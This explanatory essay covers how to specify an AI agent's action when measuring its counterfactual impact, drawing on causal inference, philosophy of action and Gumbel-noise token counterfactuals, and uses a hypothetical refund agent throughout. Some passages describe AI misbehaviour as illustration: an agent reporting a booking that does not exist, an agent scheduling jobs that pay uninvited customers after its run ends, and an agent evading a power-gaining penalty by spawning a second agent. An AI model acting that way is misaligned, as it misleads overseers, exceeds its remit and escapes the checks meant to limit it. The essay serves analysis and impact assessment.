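# Specifying what an AI system's action was when assessing its counterfactual impact

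## What a claim about an AI system's impact has to specify

The counterfactual impact of an AI system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the system acted otherwise. Investigators want to know this after an accident, developers want to know it when training a system to avoid side effects, and regulators want to know it when judging whether a product does more good than harm. Most of the theory comes from statistics, where researchers have long estimated such differences for drugs and school programmes. With AI systems, unlike most drugs, it is often unclear which pieces of software make up the system and which of the many things they did counts as the action. The size of the impact depends on how these two questions are answered and on which alternative action is used for comparison.

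### A refund the shop did not owe

A hypothetical online shop answers its customers with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses successive steps and carries them out with tools. A customer writes that a $400 coffee machine never arrived, although it did. The agent looks up the order, but the delivery record fails to load, and the model decides in its working notes to give a refund. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out, for a $400 refund. Another company's payment service moves the money. Finally, the agent writes to the customer that the refund is on its way.

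The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, feeds it the customer's message and executes its tool calls. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "an agent" to mean the scaffold and the model working together. A run is one full sequence of an agent's steps and the results returned to it. The guide distinguishes the record of a run from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In one of the guide's examples, a support agent has a refund tool, and the test has one check for the tool call, with a cap of $100, and another for whether the refund went through.

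*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) similarly divides an episode into the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the agent's closing report. In the shop example, these are the customer's message, the tool calls, the payment service's confirmation and the note about the refund. The paper's what-if questions change the prompt, so they concern what the user might have done differently, but the same episode can also support questions about the agent.

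The AI's action in this episode could be the closing message, the decision, the tool call, the payment or the whole run. To compare these candidates, we make three assumptions about the shop. Within thirty days, it pays any refund that its agent has promised in writing. Customers who get neither a refund nor reasons phone the shop, and human clerks pay one false claim in four, also within thirty days. Customers who get a refusal with reasons do not pursue the claim. The table gives the average extra amount the shop has paid out because of each candidate, calculated by replacing one candidate at a time.

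| What the analyst replaces | What stands in its place | Effect that evening | Effect after thirty days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing message | A message that does not mention the refund | $0 | $0 |
| Decision | A refusal with reasons | $400 | $400 |
| Tool call | No call, same closing message | $400 | $0 |
| Payment | A blocked transfer, with the error passed on to the customer | $400 | $300 |
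| Whole run | No reply at all | $400 | $300 |

Every row describes the same afternoon, and everyone in the shop could agree on all the facts. Removing the tool call saves nothing in the end, because the shop would still honor its written promise. Philosophers dispute whether the agent did five things here or one thing with five descriptions, but calculating the impact only requires someone to choose one of the five.

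### The formula and the five items

Write Y(a) for the outcome with the action and Y(a′) for the outcome with the alternative, meaning whatever one supposes the system to have done instead. The counterfactual effect is

Y(a) − Y(a′)

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave nearly this formula: the effect of a treatment t, relative to a control c, on a unit u, as measured by Y. He thought that discussions of causation paid too little attention to the words "relative to". Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, illustrates why they matter: smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore has no meaning until someone names the comparison. Greenland also counts doing nothing as an action, so anyone who uses it as the comparison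 still has to specify what it consists of.

In the refund table, Y(a) is $400 in every row. Only Y(a′) varies, and nobody observed it. An experimenter can observe a unit after the treatment or after the control, but never both, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He described two ways around it. An experimenter can assume that the unit is stable, as people do when they flick a light switch and assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Or an experimenter can estimate the average effect across a population, instead of the effect on a single unit, by applying the treatment to some members and the control to others.

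Greenland asks for three ingredients: a subject on whom the action falls, two or more actions that could have taken place at or over a span of time, and an outcome measured at a later point or over a later period. The subject in the refund case is the shop. His list has no entry for who acted, which seldom matters when the action is a dose of medicine and matters a good deal when the actor is a model, a scaffold and a payment service. For AI systems it is useful to state five items, given here with the values that produce the second row of the table:

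- the system: the model and its scaffold, without the payment service
- the action description: "decided to refund $400"
- the alternative: a refusal with reasons
- the outcome: money the shop pays out on this claim
- the time horizon: thirty days from the customer's message

A claim with all five filled in may still be false, but people can at least check the same claim.

The action needs a careful description because of a condition that statisticians call consistency. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states it as the assumption that there are "no other versions of the treatment", or at least none that matter for the outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* shows how easily this assumption fails. "Starting breastfeeding" covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, exclusive and supplemented feeding, and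 breast and bottle, and an infant's weight at three months may differ between these versions. "Gave the customer a refund" is just as loose, since it could mean $400 to a card, $400 in store credit or a goodwill payment of $40. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) takes up VanderWeele's suggestion that different starting times can also be versions. For example, "gave the customer a refund" covers refunds made before and after the delivery record loads, though only the earlier ones are decided without that evidence.

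A related mistake is to specify a result instead of an action. "Had the wrongful refund not happened" leaves open how the shop would have avoided it. Greenland gives the example of a lifelong heavy smoker who gets lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. How long he would have lived without the fatal cancer depends on how he avoided it. If someone had persuaded him never to start smoking, he might have lived decades longer, since his heart would have been healthier too. If a new chemotherapy had cured the tumour, he might have lived hardly any longer, because he was about to have a heart attack anyway. The shop could likewise have avoided the wrongful refund by repairing the record lookup, capping refunds at $100 or switching the agent off, and each would have affected its honest customers differently.

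### The refund as a set of equations

The table's figures depend on assumptions about what the shop and its customers would do. A structural causal model expresses such assumptions as equations that show how each variable is determined by other variables and chance. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses these models to study trained agents. Its basic pattern has three variables in order of time, each with its own random term, and the refund example fits this pattern. Let F be 1 if the customer's claim is false and 0 if it is true, let R be 1 if the agent refunds and 0 if it refuses, and let L be the money the shop pays out wrongly.

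F = U₁, where U₁ is 1 for 10% of claims

R = 1 if F = 0 or U₂ = 1, and otherwise 0, where U₂ is 1 when the delivery record fails to load, as it does for 20% of claims

L = 400 × F × R

So the agent refunds every true claim, and refunds a false one only when it cannot see the record. The third equation has no random term because every claim is for $400 and customers who are refused take no further action.

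Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The agent refunds all of the true ones and 20 of the false ones, and the shop wrongly pays $8,000. The average wrongful payment across the 920 refunded claims is about $8.70. This understates the average cost of refunding a claim, because the agent has already screened out most of the false ones. To find that cost, one has to intervene by setting a variable by hand and letting everything after it follow. In the notation of Déletang and colleagues, do(R = 1) replaces the equation for R with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. All 100 false claims are then refunded, and the average wrongful payment is $40. Under do(R = 0) it is zero, so the average effect of refunding rather than refusing is $40 a claim, more than four times the average in the records.

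Real agents show the same gap between watching and intervening. Déletang and colleagues placed two agents in a T-shaped maze where the floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side held the reward. When the reward was on the left, both agents went left with probability 0.996. The experimenters then moved the reward by hand, regardless of the floor. With the reward on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor.

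For the one customer with the coffee machine, the equations give a counterfactual in the strict sense. The shop knows that F = 1, R = 1 and L = 400. A refund on a false claim is only possible if the record failed to load, so U₁ and U₂ were both 1. If U₁ and U₂ keep those values and R is set to 0, L is 0, so the effect of this refund was $400.

With software, one can sometimes do this by experiment. Déletang and colleagues fix the random seed, which makes the whole exchange between agent and environment repeatable. They then rewind to a chosen step, change something and run the exchange forward from there. This comes close to Holland's light switch, but it works because their environment is a simulation. The shop can rerun its agent from the failed lookup, but it cannot replay how the customer would have responded.

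In the method of Déletang and colleagues, the analyst picks the model's variables, which have to be logically independent if the analyst wants to set them freely. If "refunded the customer" simply means that the money went out, nobody can set it to yes while setting the payment to zero. The analyst therefore has to describe the action before building the model, and can build the model well but still assess the wrong action.

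### Three uses, and what each leaves out

People assess impact to judge one past event, guide a system's choices in advance, or estimate the average effect of a deployment. The refund's assessed impact differs for each purpose.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish questions about what caused a past event from other causal questions. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it did so in their individual cases. Someone deciding whether to start the drug needs two forecasts, one with it and one without, and data from other people can supply both. Someone who took it and fell ill already knows both of those facts and wants to know whether the drug caused her illness. Dawid and Musio argue that only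 this backward-looking question needs counterfactuals, and that its answers keep a degree of arbitrariness that more data can reduce but cannot in general remove.

What a question about the past tends to leave unstated is the alternative. "Did the agent's refund cause the loss?" does not say whether the agent should have refused, waited for the record or called a clerk. The action description is often loose as well, and the Lipitor court shows how much can hang on it. The court found no general causation established for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but was willing to consider it for 80 mg, so "took Lipitor" was too coarse a description to have one answer. (Pfizer won, since the court did not find causation established in the individual test cases either.)

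Guidance given in advance can't depend on how things turn out. When the delivery record fails to load, the agent cannot tell a false claim from a true one, so the expected cost of refunding instead of refusing is $40, not $400. That figure also depends on which outcome is measured. L counts only wrongful payments, so it assigns no cost to refusing, even though nine times in ten refusing would withhold $400 from a customer who is owed it.

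*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews attempts to build AI systems that avoid large side effects and lists what such a system needs: a default world to compare with, a measure of impact and a model that predicts what an action will do. This list covers the alternative and the outcome but leaves out the time horizon and the system, though the review describes a problem with each. A system that looks only a short way ahead misses delayed effects, as the shop would if it blocked the tool call and forgot about the written promise. An agent can avoid a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent, if the penalty covers only the first agent's own abilities.

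*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of software agents, is unusually explicit on these points. It sets a finite horizon and has a contract name the external things that count, such as financial ledgers and third-party communications. An action has side effects if it changes the likely next state of one of these things, compared with a no-op (the system doing nothing for one or more steps), and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change by itself. Each action also has a safe default, which is the least committing way of pursuing the same intent. The contract sets this default in advance so that an operator who has seen the price cannot pick whichever comparison makes the action look harmless. This precaution seems sensible for any of the three uses, since anyone who can choose the comparison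 afterwards can largely determine the result.

To calculate the average effect of deploying the agent, suppose the shop's alternative was to have its clerks handle every claim. The clerks pay one false claim in four, so 1,000 claims would cost $10,000 in wrongful payments, compared with $8,000 with the agent. The deployment therefore saves the shop an average of $2 a claim, after counting losses such as the $400 refund.

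Drug trials estimate effects of this kind, and regulators have worked out what such an estimate must specify. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls for researchers to define the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome variable, the summary measure used for the comparison, and a plan for events such as patients switching drugs midway, all before the trial begins. Someone who copies this list for an AI product will probably specify the alternative and the outcome well enough, but not the system or the action description. "We deployed the agent" may cover a model that its developer updates every few weeks, a scaffold that the shop keeps editing, and clerks who overrule some refunds and approve others.

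## One action or several: how philosophers count what was done

By moving his arm up and down, a man operates a pump, refills a house's water supply with poisoned water, and poisons the people who live there. Elizabeth Anscombe asked in *Intention* whether he performs four actions or one. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces the modern debate about individuation to this question. Individuation means deciding whether two descriptions pick out one action or two. The same question arises for the shop's agent, which wrote a tool call, refunded a customer and paid a false claim.

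How we count actions can have practical consequences. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She got ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how each possession could deserve its own punishment if the two were not distinct actions. Anyone who counts AI incidents has a similar difficulty deciding whether consecutive log entries, such as "unauthorised payment" and "false claim paid", describe one action or two.

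Anscombe answered that the man performs one action. In those circumstances, moving his arm with his fingers round the handle is operating the pump, and operating the pump is refilling the supply and poisoning the household. She was interested in what this shows about intention. He moves his arm because he means to operate the pump, he operates the pump because he means to refill the supply, and so on. The four descriptions run from means to end, and each depends on wider circumstances than the one before.

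Donald Davidson took the same view of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) uses Hamlet to show why intention makes this view attractive. Hamlet intends to kill the man behind the curtain but not Polonius. Polonius is that man, so there is only one killing, intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

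Davidson also argued from grammar, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* explains. "Sebastian strolled through Bologna at 2 a.m." implies "Sebastian strolled through Bologna". Davidson explained this by reading the longer sentence as a claim about an event: there was a stroll, Sebastian took it, it happened in Bologna, and it happened at 2 a.m. If all of that is true, it is still true without the time. On this view, an action is like a row in a log and its descriptions are like the columns, so describing an action in a new way does not add another action.

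Deciding when two descriptions belong to the same row is harder. Davidson first proposed that events are identical if they have exactly the same causes and effects. But causes and effects are themselves events, so we have to tell events apart before we can apply the rule. He conceded that this was circular and proposed instead that events are identical if they occupy the same place at the same time. His own example of a metal ball that warms up while it rotates is awkward for this rule, because the warming and the rotation would be one event.

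### Separate actions, or parts of a larger one

Jaegwon Kim treated an event as an object's having a property at a time, which he wrote [x, P, t]. Two events are identical only if they share all three. Alvin Goldman applied this to actions in *A Theory of Human Action*. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, because someone can flip a switch without turning on a light. The man in Davidson's example therefore performs several actions. In the shop, [agent, writes a refund call, 3 p.m.] and [agent, refunds a customer, 3 p.m.] are two actions, because a refund call can fail.

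These actions are connected, but Goldman could not explain the connection by saying that they are identical. He called the connection "generation" and distinguished four kinds. The table pairs the examples that Pfeifer reports with similar examples from the refund case.

| Kind of generation | Goldman's example | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal: the act has a certain effect | Flipping the switch makes the light come on, so the man turns on the light | The tool call makes the money move, so the agent pays the customer |
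| Conventional: under a rule, the act counts as something else | A driver puts an arm out of the window and so signals a turn | The closing message counts as a promise under the shop's rules |
| Simple: the circumstances are enough | Someone jumps 6 feet 3 inches after George has jumped 6 feet, and so outjumps George | The machine had arrived, so by giving the refund the agent pays a false claim |
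| Augmentation: the description adds detail | Someone runs a mile, and runs it at 8 miles an hour | The agent gives a refund, and gives it without seeing the delivery record |

Generation differs from causation. Flipping the switch causes the light to come on, but it does not cause the man's act of turning on the light.

Critics often complain that Goldman and Kim count far too many actions. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of seminar notes, gives Goldman's reply that he accepts no action that his opponents reject, since they too believe that the man flipped the switch and that he turned on the light. The number still seems odd. Kim himself did not want Sebastian's stroll and Sebastian's leisurely stroll to be wholly separate events, so he suggested that the leisurely stroll includes the stroll.

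Jonathan Bennett thought that Kim had confused events with facts. The fact that Brutus stabbed Caesar is different from the fact that he killed him, and a historian can explain the stabbing without explaining why it was fatal. But the stabbing and the killing were the same event. This seems a useful warning for anyone reading an incident report, which mostly lists facts, because ten true sentences about what an agent did may all describe one event.

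A third group of philosophers thinks that larger actions have smaller ones as parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that "the turning on of the light" can refer to the man's act, to the light's coming on, or to the whole process that starts with his hand and ends with the light. Some philosophers identify the action with the whole process, and the flip is its first part. On this view, a refund begins with the tool call and ends when the money arrives.

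An action may depend on one of its parts without being caused by that part. In *Events*, David Lewis (1986) discusses someone who writes "Larry" and, in doing so, writes "rr". They would not have written "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause the writing of "Larry", because it was part of it. Likewise, a tool call does not cause the run it belongs to, so an analyst who reports that the refund call "led to" a run containing a refund has not found an effect of the call.

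### Lighting a room by flipping a switch

The man lit the room by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by lighting the room, or by flipping the switch. Goldman took this as evidence against the one-action view. If the flipping and the lighting are the same action, it is hard to see how the "by" relation could hold between them in only one direction.

Someone who agrees with Anscombe can answer that "by" orders descriptions from means to end, and that all of them can describe one action. The choice of description matters in other sentences too, even when they are about only one thing. The seminar notes give the example of John, who believes that Cicero was a Roman and that Tully was a Greek. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but swapping the names in a report of John's beliefs can make the report false.

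This answer works less well for plain causal claims. Pulling the trigger made the gun go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing the victim made the gun go off. The one-action theorist has to insist that this sentence is strange but true, because the killing consisted in pulling the trigger. Pfeifer, who defends the one-action view, also doubts that "by" works in only one direction. A driver signals a turn in raising his arm and raises his arm in signalling a turn, and Pfeifer sees no reason why the corresponding sentences with "by" could not both be true.

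The part-whole view handles the switch example well because a part is smaller than its whole, which gives the relation a direction. But signalling a turn seems to contain nothing beyond raising an arm under a certain rule, so the arm-raising has no larger whole to be part of. In *Actions and Events*, Beardsley (1975) divided the cases roughly here, counting two actions where Goldman found causal generation and one where Goldman found any of the other three kinds. Beardsley accepted that, as a result, a causal claim can change from true to false when someone redescribes the same event.

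None of these replies seems decisive, but the order that "by" gives is useful whoever is right. From "The agent refunded the customer by calling the tool", an engineer can infer that blocking the call would block the refund, while the call would still happen if only the transfer were blocked.

### A shot on Monday and a death a week later

Suppose someone shoots a man on Monday and the man dies a week later. If the shooting and the killing are one action, the killing also happened on Monday, so the man lived for a week after he was killed.

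On Davidson's view, a "killing" is an action that caused a death. The shot was therefore a killing, although nobody could describe it that way until the victim died. People similarly say that a president was born in a certain village, although the baby was not president at the time. This comparison makes the view somewhat less strange, but it is still awkward to say when the killing happened. Davidson eventually gave up his first answer about whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died.

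Counting the shooting and the killing as two actions does little to settle when the killing happened. Goldman required that when one act generates another, the agent does not do the first and then, later, the second, so the killing can't have started on the second Monday. If it happened on the first Monday, it came a week before the death, as it does for Davidson. The remaining possibility is that the killing lasted all week, which the part-whole view also implies. But the gunman may have slept through much of that week, and if he died on the Wednesday, he would have continued killing the victim for five days after his own death.

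A software agent can easily create such a gap. Suppose that on Friday afternoon the shop's agent mistakes a batch of delivered orders for lost ones. It schedules a job, a small program that other software will start later. The agent's run ends at 5 p.m. On Saturday the job emails fifty customers who have asked for nothing and are owed nothing, promising each $400. On Sunday it pays them. No language model runs during the weekend.

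The agent refunded these customers on Friday, according to Davidson's approach, or from Friday to Sunday, according to the part-whole view. Someone reading the bank statement would say Sunday. The choice of date affects the measured impact, because a counterfactual keeps everything before the action as it was and lets everything after it change. If the action took place on Friday, the alternative is a run that schedules nothing, so no emails or payments go out and the effect is $20,000. If the action took place on Sunday, the alternative still includes Saturday's emails but not the payments. The shop would still keep the promises in them, so after thirty days the effect is $0. An analyst who stops measuring when the run ends on Friday also gets $0.

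An assessor can avoid the philosophical dispute by recording both when the system took its last step and when the effect occurred. In this case, the alternative should start on Friday, the last time the agent could have done anything differently.

### What the action could have lacked

People who agree on how many actions occurred can still disagree about what would have happened without one of them. The situation described by "if that action had not occurred" depends on which of the action's features are what philosophers call essential, meaning that it could not have been that action without them.

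For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other, or would have been much less likely to. (He extended this to chains of events to handle backup causes.) This definition gives absurd results if events have too many essential features, or too few. If the exact time of a death were essential to it, a doctor who kept a patient alive until 4:12, when he would otherwise have died at 4:08, would have caused his death, because the death at 4:12 would not have occurred without her. If instead any death of the patient, at any time and from any cause, would have been the same death, something could cause it only if he would otherwise have lived forever.

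In Lewis's best-known example, John is tense and says "Hello" too loudly, and Fred greets him in return. Lewis argued that two events occurred. The first was essentially a saying of "Hello", and would still have occurred if John had spoken softly. The second was essentially a loud "Hello". Without the second event, John might well have said "Hello" softly and Fred would still have answered, but without the first, Fred would have had nothing to answer. John's tension helped to cause the second event but not the first. Lewis called the two events different but not distinct, like a man and his nose, and denied that either caused the other.

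The refund can be split in the same way. Suppose the $400 included a $40 delivery charge. The shop's agent had decided to refund $360 for the machine, and added the delivery charge because the customer sounded upset. The customer would have accepted either amount. If the full amount is essential to the action, then without the action the shop would have paid $360. The effect is therefore $40, the only part of the refund that the customer's tone explains. If the action is essentially a refund of some amount, then without it the agent would have refused, and if the refusal gave reasons, the effect is $400.

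The problem remains even if we count only one refund. In *Event-causation*, Bennett considers a wave that he made with his right hand. If he could have made that same wave with his left hand, then "if that wave had not occurred" does not refer to a situation in which he waves with his left hand. If that wave could only have been made with his right hand, the phrase may refer to such a situation. There is one wave in either case, and Bennett leaves open which view is correct.

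Describing an action by its circumstances causes further trouble. Lewis doubted that any event is essentially a fiddling while Rome burns, because Nero could have fiddled in the same way without a fire. "Paid a false claim" also includes a circumstance. If the customer had been honest, the agent would not have paid a false claim, but the shop would still have paid $400. An analyst who wants to change only the agent's conduct should describe the action without mentioning that the claim was false, and list the false claim among the facts to hold fixed.

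### Saying what the action is contrasted with

Jonathan Schaffer proposed in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causal claims have four places. Weber and De Bal quote his formula as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of contrasting events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes versions with a contrast only on the cause or only on the effect.

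Schaffer's four places match the formula for the counterfactual effect. The action is c, its alternative comes from C*, the actual outcome Y(a) is e, and the outcome Y(a′) belongs in E*. In the greeting example, John's saying "Hello" loudly rather than softly did not cause Fred to answer rather than stay silent, but his saying it loudly rather than keeping quiet did. We can see that both claims are true without settling how many greetings there were or which features were essential. In the shop, refunding $400 rather than $360 cost $40, and refunding $400 rather than refusing with reasons cost $400.

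Many philosophers reject this account. On the orthodox view, causation relates two things, and whether the refund caused the loss does not depend on what anyone compares the refund with. Contrasts may belong to explanation rather than causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates this with Jack, who wakes Jill by stomping about the room. "Jack's walking" and "Jack's stomping" may refer to the same event. If so, both phrases name the cause of her waking, but only "stomping" explains why she woke. A defender of the orthodox view could say the same about "loudly rather than softly".

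Another difficulty arises when the contrast is a set of several events. *Causation and contrast classes*, which supports a contrastive account, concludes that causation is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives to the cause (C*) are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect (E*). An example is the claim that refunding rather than not refunding caused the shop to pay $400 rather than nothing. "Not refunding" includes both refusing with reasons, after which the shop pays nothing, and staying silent, after which a clerk may pay the claim. These alternatives are mixed, so the claim needs a narrower contrast.

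Weber and De Bal examined Schaffer's account in law, genetics and physics and found it useful in all three, though in different ways. The case for using it to measure impact seems even stronger, whatever causation turns out to be, because the size of an effect is defined only relative to a comparison, as in Greenland's example of the smokers. Schaffer's formula leaves open which contrast to use, a choice that AI researchers have studied under the name of baselines.

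### Outputs that nobody intended

For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event only if some description of what the person did makes it intentional. He distinguished three ways of spilling coffee. If I spill it on purpose, that is my action. If I meant to empty the cup but thought it held tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, because I emptied the cup intentionally. If you jog my hand, the coffee spills but I have not acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this requirement as part of the standard conception of action.

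Davidson held that beliefs and desires cause intentional actions. Someone who denies that a language model has beliefs and desires will therefore conclude that none of its outputs is intentional under any description. The refund would then resemble the coffee spilled by a jogged hand, and the shop's agent would not be an agent in Davidson's sense. A weaker standard might still apply. The *Action* entry describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider directing its legs to cross a table, which he regarded as purposeful behaviour and so as a low-level kind of action. A program that retries a refund until the payment goes through looks at least somewhat similar, although it is debatable whether the purpose belongs to the program or to the people who built it.

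An impact claim needs only something that happened and might not have happened. This is close to Lewis's definition of an event as a localised matter of contingent fact. His examples include an electron whose presence in a field causes its acceleration, which involves no intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) describes actions as, on the face of it, a subclass of events, able to cause things in the same way as other events. It also reports a rival view, on which an action is a relation between an agent and an event they bring about. Even on that view, an analyst can take the event, such as the appearance of a refund call at 3 p.m., and ask what would have happened without it.

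Intention matters more for blame. Davidson observed that people usually mention intentions to excuse or justify what someone did, and an output produced without intention offers no such excuse or justification to assess. The lack of intention also makes it harder to choose how to describe the action. With a person, an analyst can start from what the person meant to do, and so prefer "flipped the switch" to "alerted the prowler". If a model's outputs are not intentional, the analyst needs some other reason to describe an output as a refund instead of as a string of text.

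## Choosing the level at which an output is described

The most exact description of what a language model did is a list of the tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) it produced. "Refused the request" is far less exact, since thousands of different texts would count as refusals. Anscombe might say that both describe one action, but the two descriptions lead to different comparisons. If an analyst replaces a single token, they have to work out how the rest of the message would have continued. To replace a refusal, they have to decide which texts count as refusing.

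### Replaying the random draw

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Another piece of software, the sampler, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next position.

This randomness makes it hard to tell what a different token would have led to. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. An analyst can change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. But if the model then writes "Thanks for asking", nobody can tell whether the change of colour or a new random draw caused it. Reusing the random seed does not help, because the software now starts from a longer text and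 the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions.

Chatzi and colleagues get round this by writing the sampler as an equation in a structural causal model. At each position the next token is

argmax over w of [ℓ(w) + U(w)]

which means the token w with the highest total of its logit ℓ(w) and a random number U(w). Every token gets its own U(w) at every position, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. With this kind of noise, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, worked out the same model independently.

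All the randomness is now in U, so the analyst can change a token, hold every U(w) fixed, and calculate how the text would have continued. In the colour example, the next sentence becomes "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the original sentence's form and differs only where the change to purple requires it.

A developer who has recorded the state of the random number generator at each step can reproduce the noise exactly, and the recording takes little memory. An investigator who has only the text and the model's logits has to infer the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues do this separately for each position:

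1. Draw a total score for the token that won, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits.
2. Draw a total score for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit and cut off at the winner's score.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is its noise.

Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the investigator has to repeat this procedure to see how much the possible counterfactuals vary.

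Chatzi and colleagues use a two-token example to show the effect of keeping the noise. Suppose the tokens are "refund" and "decline", with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the shop's agent drew "refund". Changing an earlier word then raises the probability of "refund" to 70%. A fresh draw would give "refund" 70% of the time, but reusing the old noise makes it certain, because noise that selected "refund" at 60% also selects it at 70%. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that a token can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own.

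Now suppose the agent had drawn "decline". At 40%, "decline" is drawn when its luck relative to "refund" is in the top 40% of cases, and after the change its luck must be in the top 30%. We already know it was in the top 40%, so "decline" is drawn again with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, compared with 30% for a fresh draw. In both cases, the observed token is more likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh draw, because we know from the original draw that its luck was good.

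These answers depend on how the sampler works, and different samplers can produce identical probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues also tried a classical sampler that lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which a single random number lands. Suppose the tokens are "ask", "refund" and "decline", in that order, and an earlier change moves their probabilities from 10%, 30% and 60% to 20%, 60% and 20%. The agent originally drew "refund". Under the Gumbel rule it would certainly have drawn "refund" again, because the probability of "refund" did not fall relative to that of either other token. On the line, "refund" originally covered 0.1 to 0.4, and "ask" now covers the first third of that range, so the agent would have drawn "ask" one time in three.

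Each token has the same probability under both samplers, so observed outputs can't show which answer is right, however many there are. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel rule mainly by precedent, because psychologists have modelled human choices similarly since the 1920s. Chatzi and colleagues prefer it for its stability, but acknowledge an argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. For an investigation, it seems better to find out which sampler the company ran.

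### How far one word reaches

Chatzi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B-Instruct to generate a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches the Golden Isle and watches its treasure fade away. They changed her name in the first sentence to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The second sentence was identical, but the story soon diverged, and Maeve ended up kissing her lost love at sunset. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. Across 4,000 single-token replacements in answers to users' questions, continuations generated with the same noise were closer to the original than those generated with fresh noise. This was also true with the classical sampler, though its continuations matched the original less closely.

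Keeping the noise can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records, and the men and women in them had the same median income. When they changed each person's sex and kept the noise, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and calculated what the edited model would have written with the same random draws. Only 54.6% moved the Louvre to Rome. Other details changed too. One sentence originally said the museum was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and the edited version said it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The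 edit also changed 10–15% of the text in sentences with random openings from Wikipedia, which were unrelated to the Louvre.

That last figure is an edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It treats a change of wording like a change of meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues separately compared Llama 3 before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The original model gave a moth's family and said it lives in Sri Lanka, while the trained model gave its genus and the name of the man who described it. Both sentences were correct. By edit distance, the trained model did something quite different, but a reader might say that both versions described the moth.

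For some purposes, people want closeness in wording. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise from students' writing and uses it to control how closely a generated text resembles the original. The shop, however, cares more about whether its agent would still have paid than about whether it would have used the same words.

### A bear, a lion and the number 2

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which counterfactuals about tokens are misleading. An agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses from a numbered menu, where 1 means facing the bear, 2 means hiding and 3 means running away. It chooses 2. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, where 2 means facing the lion and the other two options are cautious. Keeping the same token noise makes "2" more likely, so the agent's caution with the bear is treated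 as evidence that it would have been reckless with the lion.

To avoid this, Pona and colleagues add an abstraction variable, which we can write as M, for what an action means in its context. In the game, M records whether the agent was courageous or cautious. They then find the counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind M from its observed value, "cautious". The token "2" plays no part in this step.
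2. Carry that noise over to the jungle and calculate how likely each value of M is there.
3. Convert the values of M back into actions, using the jungle's own menu.

For the third step they use Bayes' rule. With s′ for the jungle, a′ for an action there and m′ for a value of M,

P(a′ | m′, s′) = P(m′ | s′, a′) × P(a′ | s′) / P(m′ | s′)

Each action that could have a given meaning gets a share of the probability based on how likely the model was to choose it and how likely it is to have that meaning. The final probabilities are the averages of these shares over the values of M from the second step.

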